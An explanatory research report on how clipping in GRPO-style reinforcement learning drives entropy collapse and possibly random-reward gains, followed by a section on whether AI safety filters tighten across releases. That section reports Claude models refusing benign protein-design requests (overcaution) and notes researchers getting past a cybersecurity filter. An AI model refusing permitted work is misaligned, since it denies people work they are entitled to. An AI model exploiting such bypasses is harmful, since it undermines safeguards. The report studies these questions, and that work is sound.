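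Entropy also fell under equal bounds in Llama 3.2 1B and in OLMo 2 1B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. It fell in Qwen both when the coin was biased and when rewards came from a normal distribution. A weak penalty on distance from the starting model (β = 0.001) did not change the direction of either limit's effect. Whether the fall in entropy explains why random rewards raise some models' benchmark scores is a separate question.

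The proof gives the direction of each limit's effect but not its size, so it doesn't explain why clip-high has the stronger effect when the bounds are equal. Part of the reason may be that the bounds are equal only as percentages. *Or Else* (Rane, Tyagi and Manry, 2026) points out that bounds of 20 percent lie at +0.182 and −0.223 on a log scale. A rewarded token therefore reaches its limit after a smaller change in log probability than a penalized one.

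### One update, repeated four ways

The best evidence about real rewards comes from an experiment by Park and colleagues that repeats the same update with and without each limit. They took Qwen2.5-3B at several stages of training and applied one ordinary update. They then copied everything that could affect the next update, including the model, the optimizer state, the batch and the random seed. They made the second update from this same starting point with neither limit, with each limit alone and with both, and measured entropy on the same texts.

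| Change in entropy, in thousandths | Clip-high off | Clip-high on |
|---|---|---|
| Clip-low off | 0 (baseline) | −1.57 |
| Clip-low on | +0.54 | −0.94 |

Entropy is measured in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). Clip-high had nearly three times the effect of clip-low on entropy, and the two together lowered it. Each limit's effect was nearly the same whether the other was on or off.

This experiment removes the rule and leaves the pushes unchanged, which is the kind of test that the library budgets example showed was needed. It also uses real rewards and AdamW, the optimizer that engineers commonly use, so the effect is not limited to coin flips or the simplified mathematics. The averages cover 18 combinations of model and batch and almost 400,000 tokens, though Park and colleagues give no error bars. The experiment measures only one update, so it cannot show how the effect adds up once each version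 of the model learns from its own answers.

### More variety, more problems solved

Full training runs show the accumulated effect, but with more noise. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics with real rewards and gave it 32 attempts at each problem in four benchmarks. The table shows averages across the benchmarks, ± the standard deviation across three training runs.

| Setting | Problems solved at least once in 32 attempts | Average share of attempts that were right |
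|---|---|---|
| Both bounds at 0.2 | 53.5 ± 2.7% | 38.0 ± 1.0% |
| Clip-low off | 50.2 ± 4.7% | 35.6 ± 1.8% |
| Clip-high off | 58.5 ± 2.6% | 38.2 ± 3.1% |

With clip-high off, the model solved more problems at least once, although a typical attempt was no better, as should happen if its answers were more varied. The gain of 5 points is about 2.3 standard errors, which is suggestive but far from conclusive with three runs per setting. It was largest on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, where the score rose from 26.3 ± 4.4 to 38.2 ± 2.5 percent. On MATH500 the score was slightly lower with clip-high off, but the difference means little because the score varied so much between runs (± 11.3). The loss from turning clip-low off is also within the noise.

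### Loosening the upper bound

If clip-high lowers entropy, raising the upper bound should slow the decline. *DAPO* raised it before Park and colleagues published their theory. With equal bounds, Qwen2.5-32B's entropy dropped quickly during training, and its answers to some questions became nearly identical. With the upper bound raised to 0.28 and the lower one left at 0.2, entropy stayed higher. The model's AIME score rose from 36 to 38 percent at this step, as part of a series of changes that raised it from 30 to 50 percent.

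*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares five settings on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table lists them from highest to lowest entropy during training.

| Upper bound | Lower bound | Entropy during training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 0.2 | Rises |
| None | None | Falls |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | Falls |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Falls |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | Falls most |

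Every difference is in the direction that Park and colleagues' theory predicts. But entropy also fell without clipping, so in this model clipping added to a fall that had another cause.

In the second row, removing both limits does not stop the fall in entropy, so raising the upper bound in the first row cannot have stopped it just by weakening clip-high. The higher bound also leaves clip-low, which pushes entropy up, at full strength. DAPO's bounds therefore act as a one-sided limit that favors higher entropy, and here that effect is strong enough to outweigh the reward's.

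A limit like that can raise entropy too far. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, found that entropy sometimes rose out of control with DAPO's bounds, for example when they trained Qwen3-32B to carry out tasks in simulated apps. Park and colleagues tried 15 pairs of bounds on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Entropy exploded at all three upper bounds when the lower bound was 0.1, but not when it was 0.15.

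In some cases the looser upper bound led to much better results, though higher entropy does not always mean a better model. Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues (2025), in *Learning on the Job*, trained Qwen3-8B on competitive programming problems. With equal bounds, entropy fell steadily and test scores were poor. Raising the upper bound made entropy rise and test scores much better. They also tried returning the upper bound to 0.2 late in training, in case a less varied model would then do better. This seemed to help slightly in mathematics but not in general.

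### A bound that responds to entropy

Petrenko and colleagues designed ADAPO, a version of DAPO that adjusts the upper bound during training. The lower bound stays at 0.2, and the upper one starts at 0.28. ADAPO multiplies the upper bound by 1.05 whenever entropy is below its initial level and by 0.95 whenever entropy is above it, keeping the bound between 0.2 and 0.32. The bound can rise from 0.28 to its maximum in three adjustments or fall to its minimum in seven.

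This is a limited restoring force, since the bound has a narrow range. It kept entropy steady in the experiments, and the models scored higher than with DAPO's fixed bounds. The upper bound is therefore a useful control, but these results are little evidence of why entropy falls under the usual bounds, because adjusting the bound can raise entropy whatever made it fall.

### A hidden limit in 16-bit arithmetic

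Petrenko and colleagues also found that rounding can make equal bounds unequal. Training software often stores the logarithms of probabilities in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. Between −8 and −4, its values are 1/32 apart, which is coarse when the upper bound is only 0.182 away.

The rounding errors go up and down about equally, but the program converts the difference between two logarithms back into a ratio, which makes upward errors larger than downward ones. An error of +0.05 multiplies the ratio by 1.051 and an error of −0.05 multiplies it by 0.951, for an average of 1.001. This average bias is small, but when Petrenko and colleagues compared the rounded calculation with a full-precision one, the rounded ratios hit the upper bound more often and the lower bound less often. This is similar to tightening clip-high and loosening clip-low, both of which lower entropy.

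In one set of runs with DAPO's bounds on Qwen3-8B, entropy collapsed despite the higher upper bound. After the researchers corrected the rounding of the logarithms and switched training to a more precise 16-bit format, entropy rose rapidly. Because they made both changes at once, the reversal does not show how much the hidden limit contributed. It does mean that comparisons of clipping settings can mislead if the software rounds the ratios.

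### What real rewards do by themselves

A model can lose variety by getting better, even without clipping. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 25 percent of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits. As training makes the right answer more likely, entropy rises to 1 bit when the model is right half of the time, then falls to 0.19 bits when it is right 97 percent of the time. Whether a reward raises or lowers entropy depends on whether it favors what the model already tends to do.

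Pretrained models often favor the right answer already, so real rewards tend to lower entropy. Park and colleagues found that, with clip-high off and clip-low at 0.2, entropy rose when the rewards were random and fell when they were real. They attribute the fall to training that suppresses wrong lines of reasoning.

In experiments by Hao and colleagues, entropy collapsed rapidly when the model learned only from correct answers and stayed high when it learned only from wrong ones. Jin and colleagues likewise identify rewarded tokens as the main driver of entropy collapse. Most tokens a model writes are ones to which it gave a high probability, so rewarding a whole answer mostly makes already likely choices more likely.

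A model does not have to lose variety to improve. Jin and colleagues added an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended higher than without the bonus.

The number of updates per batch also matters. The models that Petrenko and colleagues trained with GRPO, using several updates per batch, lost nearly 90 percent of their entropy. They lost considerably less with RLOO, which makes one update per batch, so clipping would have no effect. The difference cannot all be credited to clipping, because repeated updates on the same answers also strengthen the effect of the reward. Jin and colleagues found that more updates per batch made entropy fall faster under equal bounds and rise faster under DAPO's bounds.

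### Training without a working clip

Removing the clip isn't always a workable remedy, because training is sometimes unstable without it. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on a game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. With two updates per batch, GRPO was stable with the clip and unstable without it.

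They then made one update per batch, so that *r* was always 1 and the clip never took effect. The model improved at first, but later its reward collapsed and it moved far from where it had started. With a weak penalty on distance from the starting model, the reward still fell to zero around step 900. In this collapse the model stopped solving the task, which is a different failure from entropy collapse.

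Other results conflict with this. Jin and colleagues saw no instability without clipping when the number of updates per batch was small, and Petrenko and colleagues got their best scores from RLOO. Even in Zhang and colleagues' own experiments, a variant called Dr. GRPO remained stable without clipping for the 300 steps they ran. GRPO divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in its group, which can make updates larger. Dr. GRPO and RLOO skip this division, which may explain part of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues also tested only models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters.

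Their replacement for the clip ignores any answer whose tokens had an average probability above about 86 percent. Training remained stable, even with one update per batch, and entropy stayed higher than with GRPO. Some limit may be necessary in such cases, but it need not hold back rare tokens.

The clip also limits change less than its bounds suggest. Petrenko and colleagues argue that clipping at 0.2 keeps entropy within 20 percent of its previous value in each round. Even if this always held, ten rounds could remove 89 percent of the entropy. A token's *r* can also move outside the bounds. Once it does, the clip removes that token's own contribution to the update, but updates for other tokens can still move *r* further because all tokens share the same parameters.

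Rane and colleagues measured how far token probabilities move past the clipping bounds. They trained Llama 3.2 1B with GRPO and with a version in which the push on a token fades smoothly to zero instead of stopping abruptly. Near the end of training, the average absolute change in a token's natural log probability within a round was mostly between 5 and 13 with either version. A change of 5 multiplies or divides a probability by about 148, while the upper bound allows a factor of 1.2. With the two PPO versions they tried, the average change was much smaller, about 0.3 to 0.5, but still outside the bounds.

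Smoothing the boundary did not stop the movement. But the smooth version still limits each token on only one side, and Rane and colleagues measured the size of the changes, not their direction or effect on entropy. They also ran only three seeds, with two answers per question. Their result is evidence against relying on the clip to limit how much a policy changes, but it does not show how much the clip contributes to entropy collapse.

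### An experiment that could settle it

The missing experiment would compare full training runs, with real rewards, under the usual bounds and under a pair whose effects on entropy cancel. The program could find that pair by repeating occasional updates with and without each limit, as Park and colleagues did, and adjusting the upper bound until the net effect on entropy was zero. These runs would still use clipping, so they would be less likely to crash than runs without it. Unlike ADAPO's bounds, these would not depend on the level of entropy, so the reward could still lower it. All runs would need the same starting model, the same number of updates per batch and full-precision ratios.

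If entropy fell almost as far with the balanced bounds as with the usual ones, the reward would be the main cause. If most of the fall disappeared, the clip would be the main cause in that model. A second pair of runs, with rewards assigned by coin flip, would check the method, since entropy should fall under the usual bounds and stay roughly level under the balanced ones.

Park and colleagues say one full run takes about 240 hours of computing on an H100, a high-end Nvidia chip. Five runs with each of the two pairs of bounds would take about 2,400 hours, plus time for the repeated updates. Their published experiments used roughly 10,000 hours.

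## Do gains from random rewards come from clipping?

Some language models score much better on a mathematics test after training in which a coin flip decides every reward. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to clipping. If so, this strongly supports the view that one-sided limits cause drift by themselves, because random rewards push equally in both directions and only the limit favors one. But other researchers think the models had memorized the test, and some have seen similar gains without clipping. So far, the evidence supports clipping as the cause of falling entropy under random rewards, but not of higher scores.

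### A coin flip worth 21 points

Shao and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of math problems. The model solved 49.4 percent of them before training. Rewarding right answers raised that by 29.1 points, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4. The gain eventually reached 15 to 20 points whether the chance of a reward was 70, 50, 30 or 0.1 percent. When the chance was zero, the model didn't change, because every advantage was zero. A 50 percent chance of reward penalizes right answers as often as it rewards them, so the gain cannot come from most of the rewarded answers being right.

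The model that Shao and colleagues studied wrote Python code in 65 percent of its answers before training, although it could not run the code and had to produce the output itself. It was right in 61 percent of the answers with code and 28 percent of those without. After training on random rewards, it used code in up to 95.6 percent of its answers. Shao and colleagues argue that because clipping holds back rare tokens more than common ones, it strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, which in this model is useful. They left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of the paper and gave clipping as the explanation in the February 2026 version.

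Writing code more often can account for about half of the gain. If the model's accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, raising the share of answers that use code from 65 to 95.6 percent would have added only about 10 points. Its answers must also have improved in other ways, and Shao and colleagues mention that the model repeated itself less.

Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, and made some of them worse. To test the role of clipping, Shao and colleagues removed it from the Qwen runs in three ways. One was to switch it off in the software, and the other two changed the batch sizes so that the model made only one update per batch and the clip could not take effect. None of the three methods gave a reliable gain in 650 steps, but results without clipping varied greatly with the random seed, and some runs improved a lot. The test therefore shows that gains were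 less dependable without clipping, but it does not show that they require it.

### Similar gains without any training

Changing the prompt can raise the model's score by nearly as much as random rewards do. Shao and colleagues made the model begin every answer with a sentence saying it would use Python. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, they report that an irrelevant prompt of "lorem ipsum" placeholder text worked even better.

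| Change to Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Python sentence at the start of each answer, no training | 15.0 |
| Irrelevant placeholder text in the prompt, no training | 19.4 |
| Training with random rewards | 21.4 |
| Training with true rewards | 29.1 |

The starting score of 49.4 percent was therefore well below what the model could already do. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that one reason was the usual chat template, a fixed format that wraps each question. The template lowers this model's score considerably because its developers had not trained it on such a format. Much of the gain from training only brought the model back to its score without the template. A related model that Alibaba had trained on the template gained little.

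Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if training improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat what ordinary prompting achieves without the training. By that standard, the model learned very little from random rewards. They mostly changed how it answered, and many kinds of small changes to the model might do that.

### Problems the model had seen before

Wu and colleagues think the model was recalling the answers. They showed it the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. It also gave the right answer to 53.6 percent of these incomplete problems. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems newer than the model, it reproduced none of the endings and answered 2 percent correctly.

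Shao and colleagues measured larger gains on the tests that the model has memorized better. The AIME competition is useful for comparison because it has new problems every year.

| Test | Endings the model reproduced | Gain from random rewards, in points |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 20% | 10.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | between −0.4 and 4.5 |

The last row gives the range across every kind of reward tested except true rewards. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth more than 3 points, but the pattern is still what memorization would produce.

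Wu and colleagues also trained the model on new, long arithmetic problems generated by a program. True rewards improved it steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. This is good evidence that the model does not learn mathematics from random rewards. It is weaker evidence that memory explains the earlier gains, because long arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 problems in other ways. For example, a habit of writing code may help with only one of the two.

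Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the memorized answers inside the network. They used models that Shao and colleagues had trained, and measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. During training, perplexity fell on the answers to MATH-500 problems but rose on the full text of problem and answer. On LiveMathBench it stayed high. They traced the recall of answers to layers 18 to 20, and could strengthen or weaken particular neurons there to raise or lower the score on problems the model had probably seen.

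This makes memorization more plausible, with two reservations. First, Yan and colleagues chose their test cases by assuming that a problem had leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but a change of style could also cause that. Second, they tracked perplexity in a model trained to match common wrong answers. Unlike coin flips, those rewards carry information, because many of the wrong answers are close to the right ones.

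Memorization and clipping can both contribute to the gains. If the model had stored the answers, something in training still had to make it give them more often, and clipping could do that by making its most likely responses even more likely. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Yan and colleagues compared training with and without the clip.

### Gains with the clip switched off

*Exploration vs Exploitation* challenges the clipping explanation most directly. The researchers repeated the experiment with nearly the same settings but a different prompt, running it several times with the clip and several times without. Accuracy often rose without clipping and fell in some of the runs with it. They also tried tighter bounds of 0.15 and 0.1, with six runs each. Some runs failed to improve, and the successful ones reached about 70 percent whatever the bound. If clipping produced the gain, a tighter clip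 should have changed it.

A Llama model trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1 also improved without clipping, from 65.6 to 76.6 percent on MATH-500 in 100 steps, before training broke down at around step 150. The paper presents this as evidence that the gains do not depend on memorized problems, but it is inconsistent about contamination. In one passage it says that MATH-500 had contaminated both the original Llama model and its teacher, and in another it treats the Llama family as clean.

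The paper attributes the gains to strong models losing less when rewards are wrong, but in the formulas a smaller loss does not produce a gain. Suppose that 12 of a group's 16 answers are right. True rewards would give those 12 answers advantages that add up to 3, before GRPO divides by the spread. With coin-flip rewards, the average loss is also 3, which leaves nothing. If only eight answers are right, the total is 4 and the average loss is 4. The stronger model loses less because its total under true rewards is smaller. This can explain why strong models' scores fluctuate less during training, but not why they rise.

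*Heuristics Considered Harmful* (Oertell, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) reports a third result. Two training methods that don't use clipping, RLOO and REBEL, left the same Qwen model's accuracy flat under random rewards, while GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another.

| Experiment | With clipping | Without clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Rose by about 21 points | No reliable gain, large differences between seeds |
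| *Exploration vs Exploitation* | Rose in some runs, fell in others | Often rose |
| Oertell and colleagues | Rose with one seed, fell with another | Flat |

The settings differed too much for a direct comparison. Oertell and colleagues used a fifth of the learning rate, half the batch size, different training problems and a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. Smaller steps alone could keep a model close to its starting score, although GRPO's scores still moved in their experiments. In all three experiments, the same method could produce quite different results between runs, so a handful of runs is weak evidence for either side.

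### One clipped token in a thousand

Clipping's effect on entropy is much clearer. In the Qwen runs in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Entropy had also fallen with clipping in Park and colleagues' coin-flip experiments.

Entropy can rise without clipping even though the rewards carry no information. Suppose a model chooses between two options and picks one 10 percent of the time. A random reward multiplies or divides the odds of that option by 2.7, with equal chance. Its probability becomes either 23 percent or 4 percent, and the average entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.51 bits. If the option starts at 40 percent, the same updates lower the average entropy from 0.97 to 0.83 bits. With small updates, entropy rises on average if the less likely option has a probability below 17.6 percent. In sampled answers to 500 questions, the model's choices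 were uneven enough for entropy to rise on 358 of the questions.

Clipping therefore reversed the trend in entropy while affecting, on average, about 0.1 percent of tokens and never more than 0.2 percent. The paper cites this low share as a reason to doubt that clipping could improve accuracy. But if clipping so few tokens can reverse the trend in entropy, the low share alone cannot rule out an effect on accuracy.

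### A small bias against a large random signal

The researchers also argue that the correction clip-high makes to the training signal is too small to teach the model anything. They calculate that, for a single answer, the unclipped signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction.

That conclusion does not follow, because the comparison leaves out direction. Under random rewards the unclipped signal averages zero, so its total grows only with the square root of the number of updates, like the scatter of the capped random walk. If a correction always pointed the same way, its total would grow in proportion to the number of updates. None of the studies includes this calculation, but counting the correction in one update as 1 makes the difference easy to see.

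| Updates | Random signal, typical total | Correction, if its direction is constant | Correction, if its direction is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 170 | 100 | 10 |
| 300 | 294 | 300 | 17 |
| 1,200 | 589 | 1,200 | 35 |

A constant correction catches up after 17², or 289, updates, well within an ordinary training run. These numbers are only an illustration, because the factor of 17 is a minimum and compares values of the training objective, not changes in the model. With a factor of 100, the correction would need 10,000 updates. But averaging over the roughly 2,000 answers in each batch shrinks a random signal about 45-fold and leaves a constant one unchanged, so the correction could catch up much sooner.

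For entropy, the correction seems to keep the same direction, which is what matters. The theory of clip-high and clip-low predicts a constant direction wherever one token is far more likely than the rest, and the steady fall in entropy in the clipped runs is consistent with this.

There is no similar reason to expect clipping to raise accuracy. Strengthening the model's most likely response helps on problems where that response is right and hurts where it is wrong. Suppose a model solves one problem 70 percent of the time and another 30 percent. If clipping moves these rates to 90 and 10 percent, the model becomes much more predictable, but its average accuracy is still 50 percent. When the researchers trained the Qwen model on harder problems from past AIME competitions, entropy fell but accuracy fluctuated and hardly improved.

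The direction of the bias may also differ between runs. Oertell and colleagues tested GRPO on a choice between two equally good options and found that it favored whichever was more likely at the start. If the choice between code and plain language works the same way, the bias favors code as long as the model uses it more than half the time. If code use fell below half early in a run, the model would move towards plain language instead. This could explain why GRPO helped with one seed and hurt with another, but nobody has tested it.

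### What would settle it

There is good evidence that clipping causes the change in entropy, since random rewards rule out the reward as a cause and removing the clip reverses the trend. The evidence that it raises accuracy is weak, because scores have risen without clipping and fallen with it, and a new prompt can produce nearly as large a gain. Clipping may still make a gain more likely in a model whose existing tendencies happen to be useful.

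Gupta and Joshi (2026) consider the cause of the gains an open question in *Checking the Checkers*, their survey of 58 studies. The question matters beyond this one model because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that train a model use one from the Qwen family. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers include random rewards as a control when they test a training method.

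Researchers could settle this question by training the same model on random rewards with both limits, with neither, with clip-high alone and with clip-low alone. If clipping causes the gain by strengthening habits, code use should rise fastest with clip-high alone and fall with clip-low alone. If scores rise equally often in all four settings, clipping is not the cause. The researchers would need to start from the best prompt they can find, so that a change of style alone does not count as progress. They would also need to test on both old problems and problems newer than the model.

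Experiments should also include a model with a common but harmful habit. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, uses code in 92 percent of its answers to MATH-500. It gets 40 percent of those answers right, compared with 62 percent of its answers without code. If clipping strengthens habits, random rewards should make this model use even more code and solve fewer problems. If the gains come from memorization, its scores on the old problems should rise, since it also reproduced the endings of 21 percent of the MATH-500 problems.

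The experiment would need many runs. Suppose final scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points. With six runs per setting, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 5.8 points, so a true effect of 10 points could easily go unnoticed. With 16 runs per setting, the standard error falls to 3.5 points, and a 10-point effect would usually show.

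## Do safety filters tighten from one model release to the next?

A safety filter will drift towards refusal if its operator hears about most of the harmful requests it lets through but few of the harmless ones it blocks. In a test from May 2026, refusals of harmless biology requests more than doubled between two versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic blocked even more biology in June, then undid much of that in August. The record so far therefore shows large moves in both directions rather than steady tightening, although Anthropic's strongest public models still seem to block the protein-design work that made up most of the test.

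### A threshold that follows complaints

Suppose a filter's operator lowers its threshold for blocking a request by *a* after each report of a harmful request that got through, and raises it by *b* after each report of a harmless request that the filter blocked. If *M* reports of the first kind and *F* of the second arrive in a month, the threshold changes by

$$bF - aM$$

As the threshold falls, the filter misses less harm and blocks more harmless requests, so *M* shrinks and *F* grows until the two terms cancel. If the threshold then moves away from that point in either direction, the reports push it back.

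Where the threshold settles depends on how many false blocks people report. Suppose that at a threshold of *t* percent, the filter lets through 10*t* harmful requests a month and blocks 40/*t* harmless ones. Suppose also that people report every miss and that both steps are 0.01 percentage points.

| Share of false blocks reported | Threshold settles at | Harmful requests allowed per month | Harmless requests blocked per month |
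|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2% | 20 | 20 |
| One in 4 | 1% | 10 | 40 |
| One in 100 | 0.2% | 2 | 200 |
| None | Never settles | Keeps falling | Keeps rising |

In the last row the operator only tightens the filter, as in the earlier example, and the threshold falls from 2 percent to about 0.6 percent in a year. In the third row the drift stops, but only after the filter has become ten times as strict. An operator who knew that people report one false block in 100 could make *b* 100 times as large as *a*, and the threshold would settle at 2 percent again. Whether 2 percent is the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

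Users plausibly report few false blocks, because someone whose harmless question is blocked may rephrase it or use another company's model. If filters worked as in the last row, each new release would refuse more of a fixed set of harmless requests and hardly ever answer one that its predecessor had refused.

### 141 prompts about proteins

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tests for differences of this kind with 47 protein-design tasks, each written in three versions that ask for the same kind of work on different proteins. One task is to design a binder, a protein that attaches tightly to another. The target is the human protein EGFR in the benign version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version, and a toxin made by *Staphylococcus* in the dual-use version. "Dual-use" means that the same knowledge could serve research or a weapon. The researchers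 sorted proteins by official lists, such as the US government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, instead of judging each prompt themselves.

The researchers gave all 141 prompts to 19 models, five times each, with a short instruction to act as a helpful research assistant. For most of the models, a panel of three other AI models classified each answer. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1 percent for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6 percent for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Six models refused more than 30 percent of the benign prompts, and four of those were Anthropic's. The other 13 refused 6 percent or less, so any pressure towards refusal has not affected all developers equally.

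The panel included three successive versions of Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's main lines of models.

| Share of answers that were refusals | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign prompts | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline prompts | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Dual-use prompts | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A prompt counts as refused here if the model refused it in most of the five attempts. By that measure, nothing changed between Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Opus 4.7 then refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, 21 of them benign and two borderline, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused.

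Judging by its overall refusal rate, Opus 4.6 refused about 106 of the 141 prompts and answered about 35. Opus 4.7 could have started answering any of the 106, but it answered none of them, and it refused roughly two thirds of the 35 that Opus 4.6 had answered.

Weidener and colleagues call the change a regression because the stricter version refused more benign prompts but no more dual-use ones. The gap between the refusal rates for dual-use and benign prompts shrank from 67 percentage points to 23. All three versions refused all 15 extra prompts that openly asked for something harmful, so the stricter version could not improve on the others there either.

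The score counts refusing a dual-use prompt as correct, but these prompts have a legitimate research purpose. For example, a protein that binds to a toxin could be the start of an antidote. The earlier versions may therefore have already been too strict on prompts where they received full marks.

### One jump is weak evidence of a ratchet

Three versions allow only two comparisons, and the first showed no change. A single decision to block more protein design would produce the same numbers as a threshold gradually lowered after complaints. The 23 prompts also come from a few kinds of task, including eight on binder design, so one rule change could have changed the results for many of them at once. A significance test that treated them as 23 independent decisions would overstate the evidence.

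All three versions were also tested in May 2026, so the figures may not reflect how Anthropic served the older models when they were new. If Anthropic changed an older model's filter after release, the table would not show it.

Many of the refusals probably come from outside the model. Anthropic uses separate, smaller AI systems called classifiers to check requests and answers, and it can replace a classifier without retraining the model. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 refused almost the same share of benign prompts (32 to 33 percent), possibly because they share a filter. On the 15 openly harmful prompts, every refusal from Anthropic's models came back as a filtered response.

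Weidener and colleagues rely more on another figure: 99.8 percent of the refusals from Anthropic's models were labeled as citing safety policy. Their rules gave filtered responses that label automatically, so the figure is weak evidence of how the refusals were worded or reached.

A rerun of 36 prompts under four instructions is more informative. One instruction described the user as a credentialed researcher doing approved work, and another told the model to refuse when in doubt. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 refused every borderline and dual-use prompt under all four. For three models from other companies, the overall refusal rate varied by 27 to 87 percentage points, mostly because of the instruction to refuse when in doubt. A filter that ignores the instructions would explain the difference, but a model trained to refuse firmly might behave the same way.

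SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* reports that users also blamed a filter, an updated classifier that enforces Anthropic's usage policy. In April 2026 they filed more than 30 reports about blocked requests in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, including requests for computational structural biology. If Opus 4.7 was blocking most harmless protein design, these reports would cover only a tiny share of the false blocks.

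The benchmark's five authors all work at Applied Scientific Intelligence and write as builders of automated protein-design systems. A single refusal can stop a whole run of such a system, so the company needs models that answer. The main prompts, code and results are public, so the counts are easy to check. This need matters more for the labels, because the authors count a request as benign if the protein is human and carries no biosecurity flag, while Anthropic treats molecular design in general as dual-use.

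### What Anthropic did next

Anthropic's filters became even stricter on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, with almost all biology requests blocked. A weaker Claude model answers the blocked requests instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that a wide filter let everyone else use the model sooner. Across all topics, Anthropic expected the safeguards to trigger in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

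A rise in refusals of this kind may not be drift. A more capable model does more damage when it helps the wrong person, so the right threshold for refusing a request is lower. Filters could therefore tighten with each more capable release even if the operator handles reports without bias. But this is a weaker defense of the jump at Opus 4.7 if the harmless requests it blocked carried almost no risk.

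A second case from June looks much more like the downward step *a*. Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite filters meant to prevent it. On 12 June the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both for all users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the one working attack demonstration. Even so, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, and accepted that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding.

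Two of the company's models had gone offline for more than two weeks because of one report, while wrongly blocking a programmer does it little harm. An operator under such pressure has good reason to tighten its filters after a miss, even a harmless one.

But Anthropic later loosened both filters. In August it rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should block, spelled out harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85 percent. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the cybersecurity filter on Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, wrongly blocks requests less often than Fable 5's did at launch. The launch filter predates the Amazon report, so the June tightening did not last. The new filter still triggers more often than the one on Claude Opus 5, which is less capable at cybersecurity.

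Anthropic's way of measuring false blocks may help explain the reversal. For Fable 5.1, it sampled past conversations about cybersecurity and had a language model decide which were purely defensive. It then measured how many of those its filters would block. An operator who does this no longer depends on user complaints to learn about false blocks, so its filter is closer to the case in the first row of the earlier table than to the one in the last.

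### Protein design is still blocked

The August update mainly helped with health questions, education and clinical work. Requests about molecular design, virology and toxicology still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. If those fields made up less than 15 percent of the earlier blocks, total blocks could fall by 85 percent without unblocking any of their requests.

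Fable 5.1 kept the same biology safeguards. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* listed a protein-design score of 85.1 percent for Mythos 5.2 but no score for Fable 5.2, which is the same model with stricter filters. Anthropic says it reports Mythos results for tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. Life scientists can apply for access to the less restricted version, which exempts vetted researchers without changing the public filter.

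Anthropic and *RefusalBench* also count false positives differently. In September Anthropic listed biology among the categories in which its false-positive rates were lowest. Its system card describes a false positive as a case where the classifier blocks something it is not meant to block. The classifier is meant to block molecular design, so Anthropic does not count a blocked request about a harmless human protein as a false positive, but *RefusalBench* does. A company can therefore accurately report a falling false-positive rate while protein designers see no improvement.

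### Refusals by the model itself

Recent Claude models hardly ever refuse harmless requests when the extra filters are switched off. Anthropic tested this with prompts on sensitive subjects in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The table lists three models in order of release, with results for the API, which gives developers direct access, followed by results for the claude.ai chat service, where Anthropic adds its own instructions.

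| | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai | Harmful requests helped, API | Harmful requests helped, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 3.1% | 0.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 3.7% | 1.5% |
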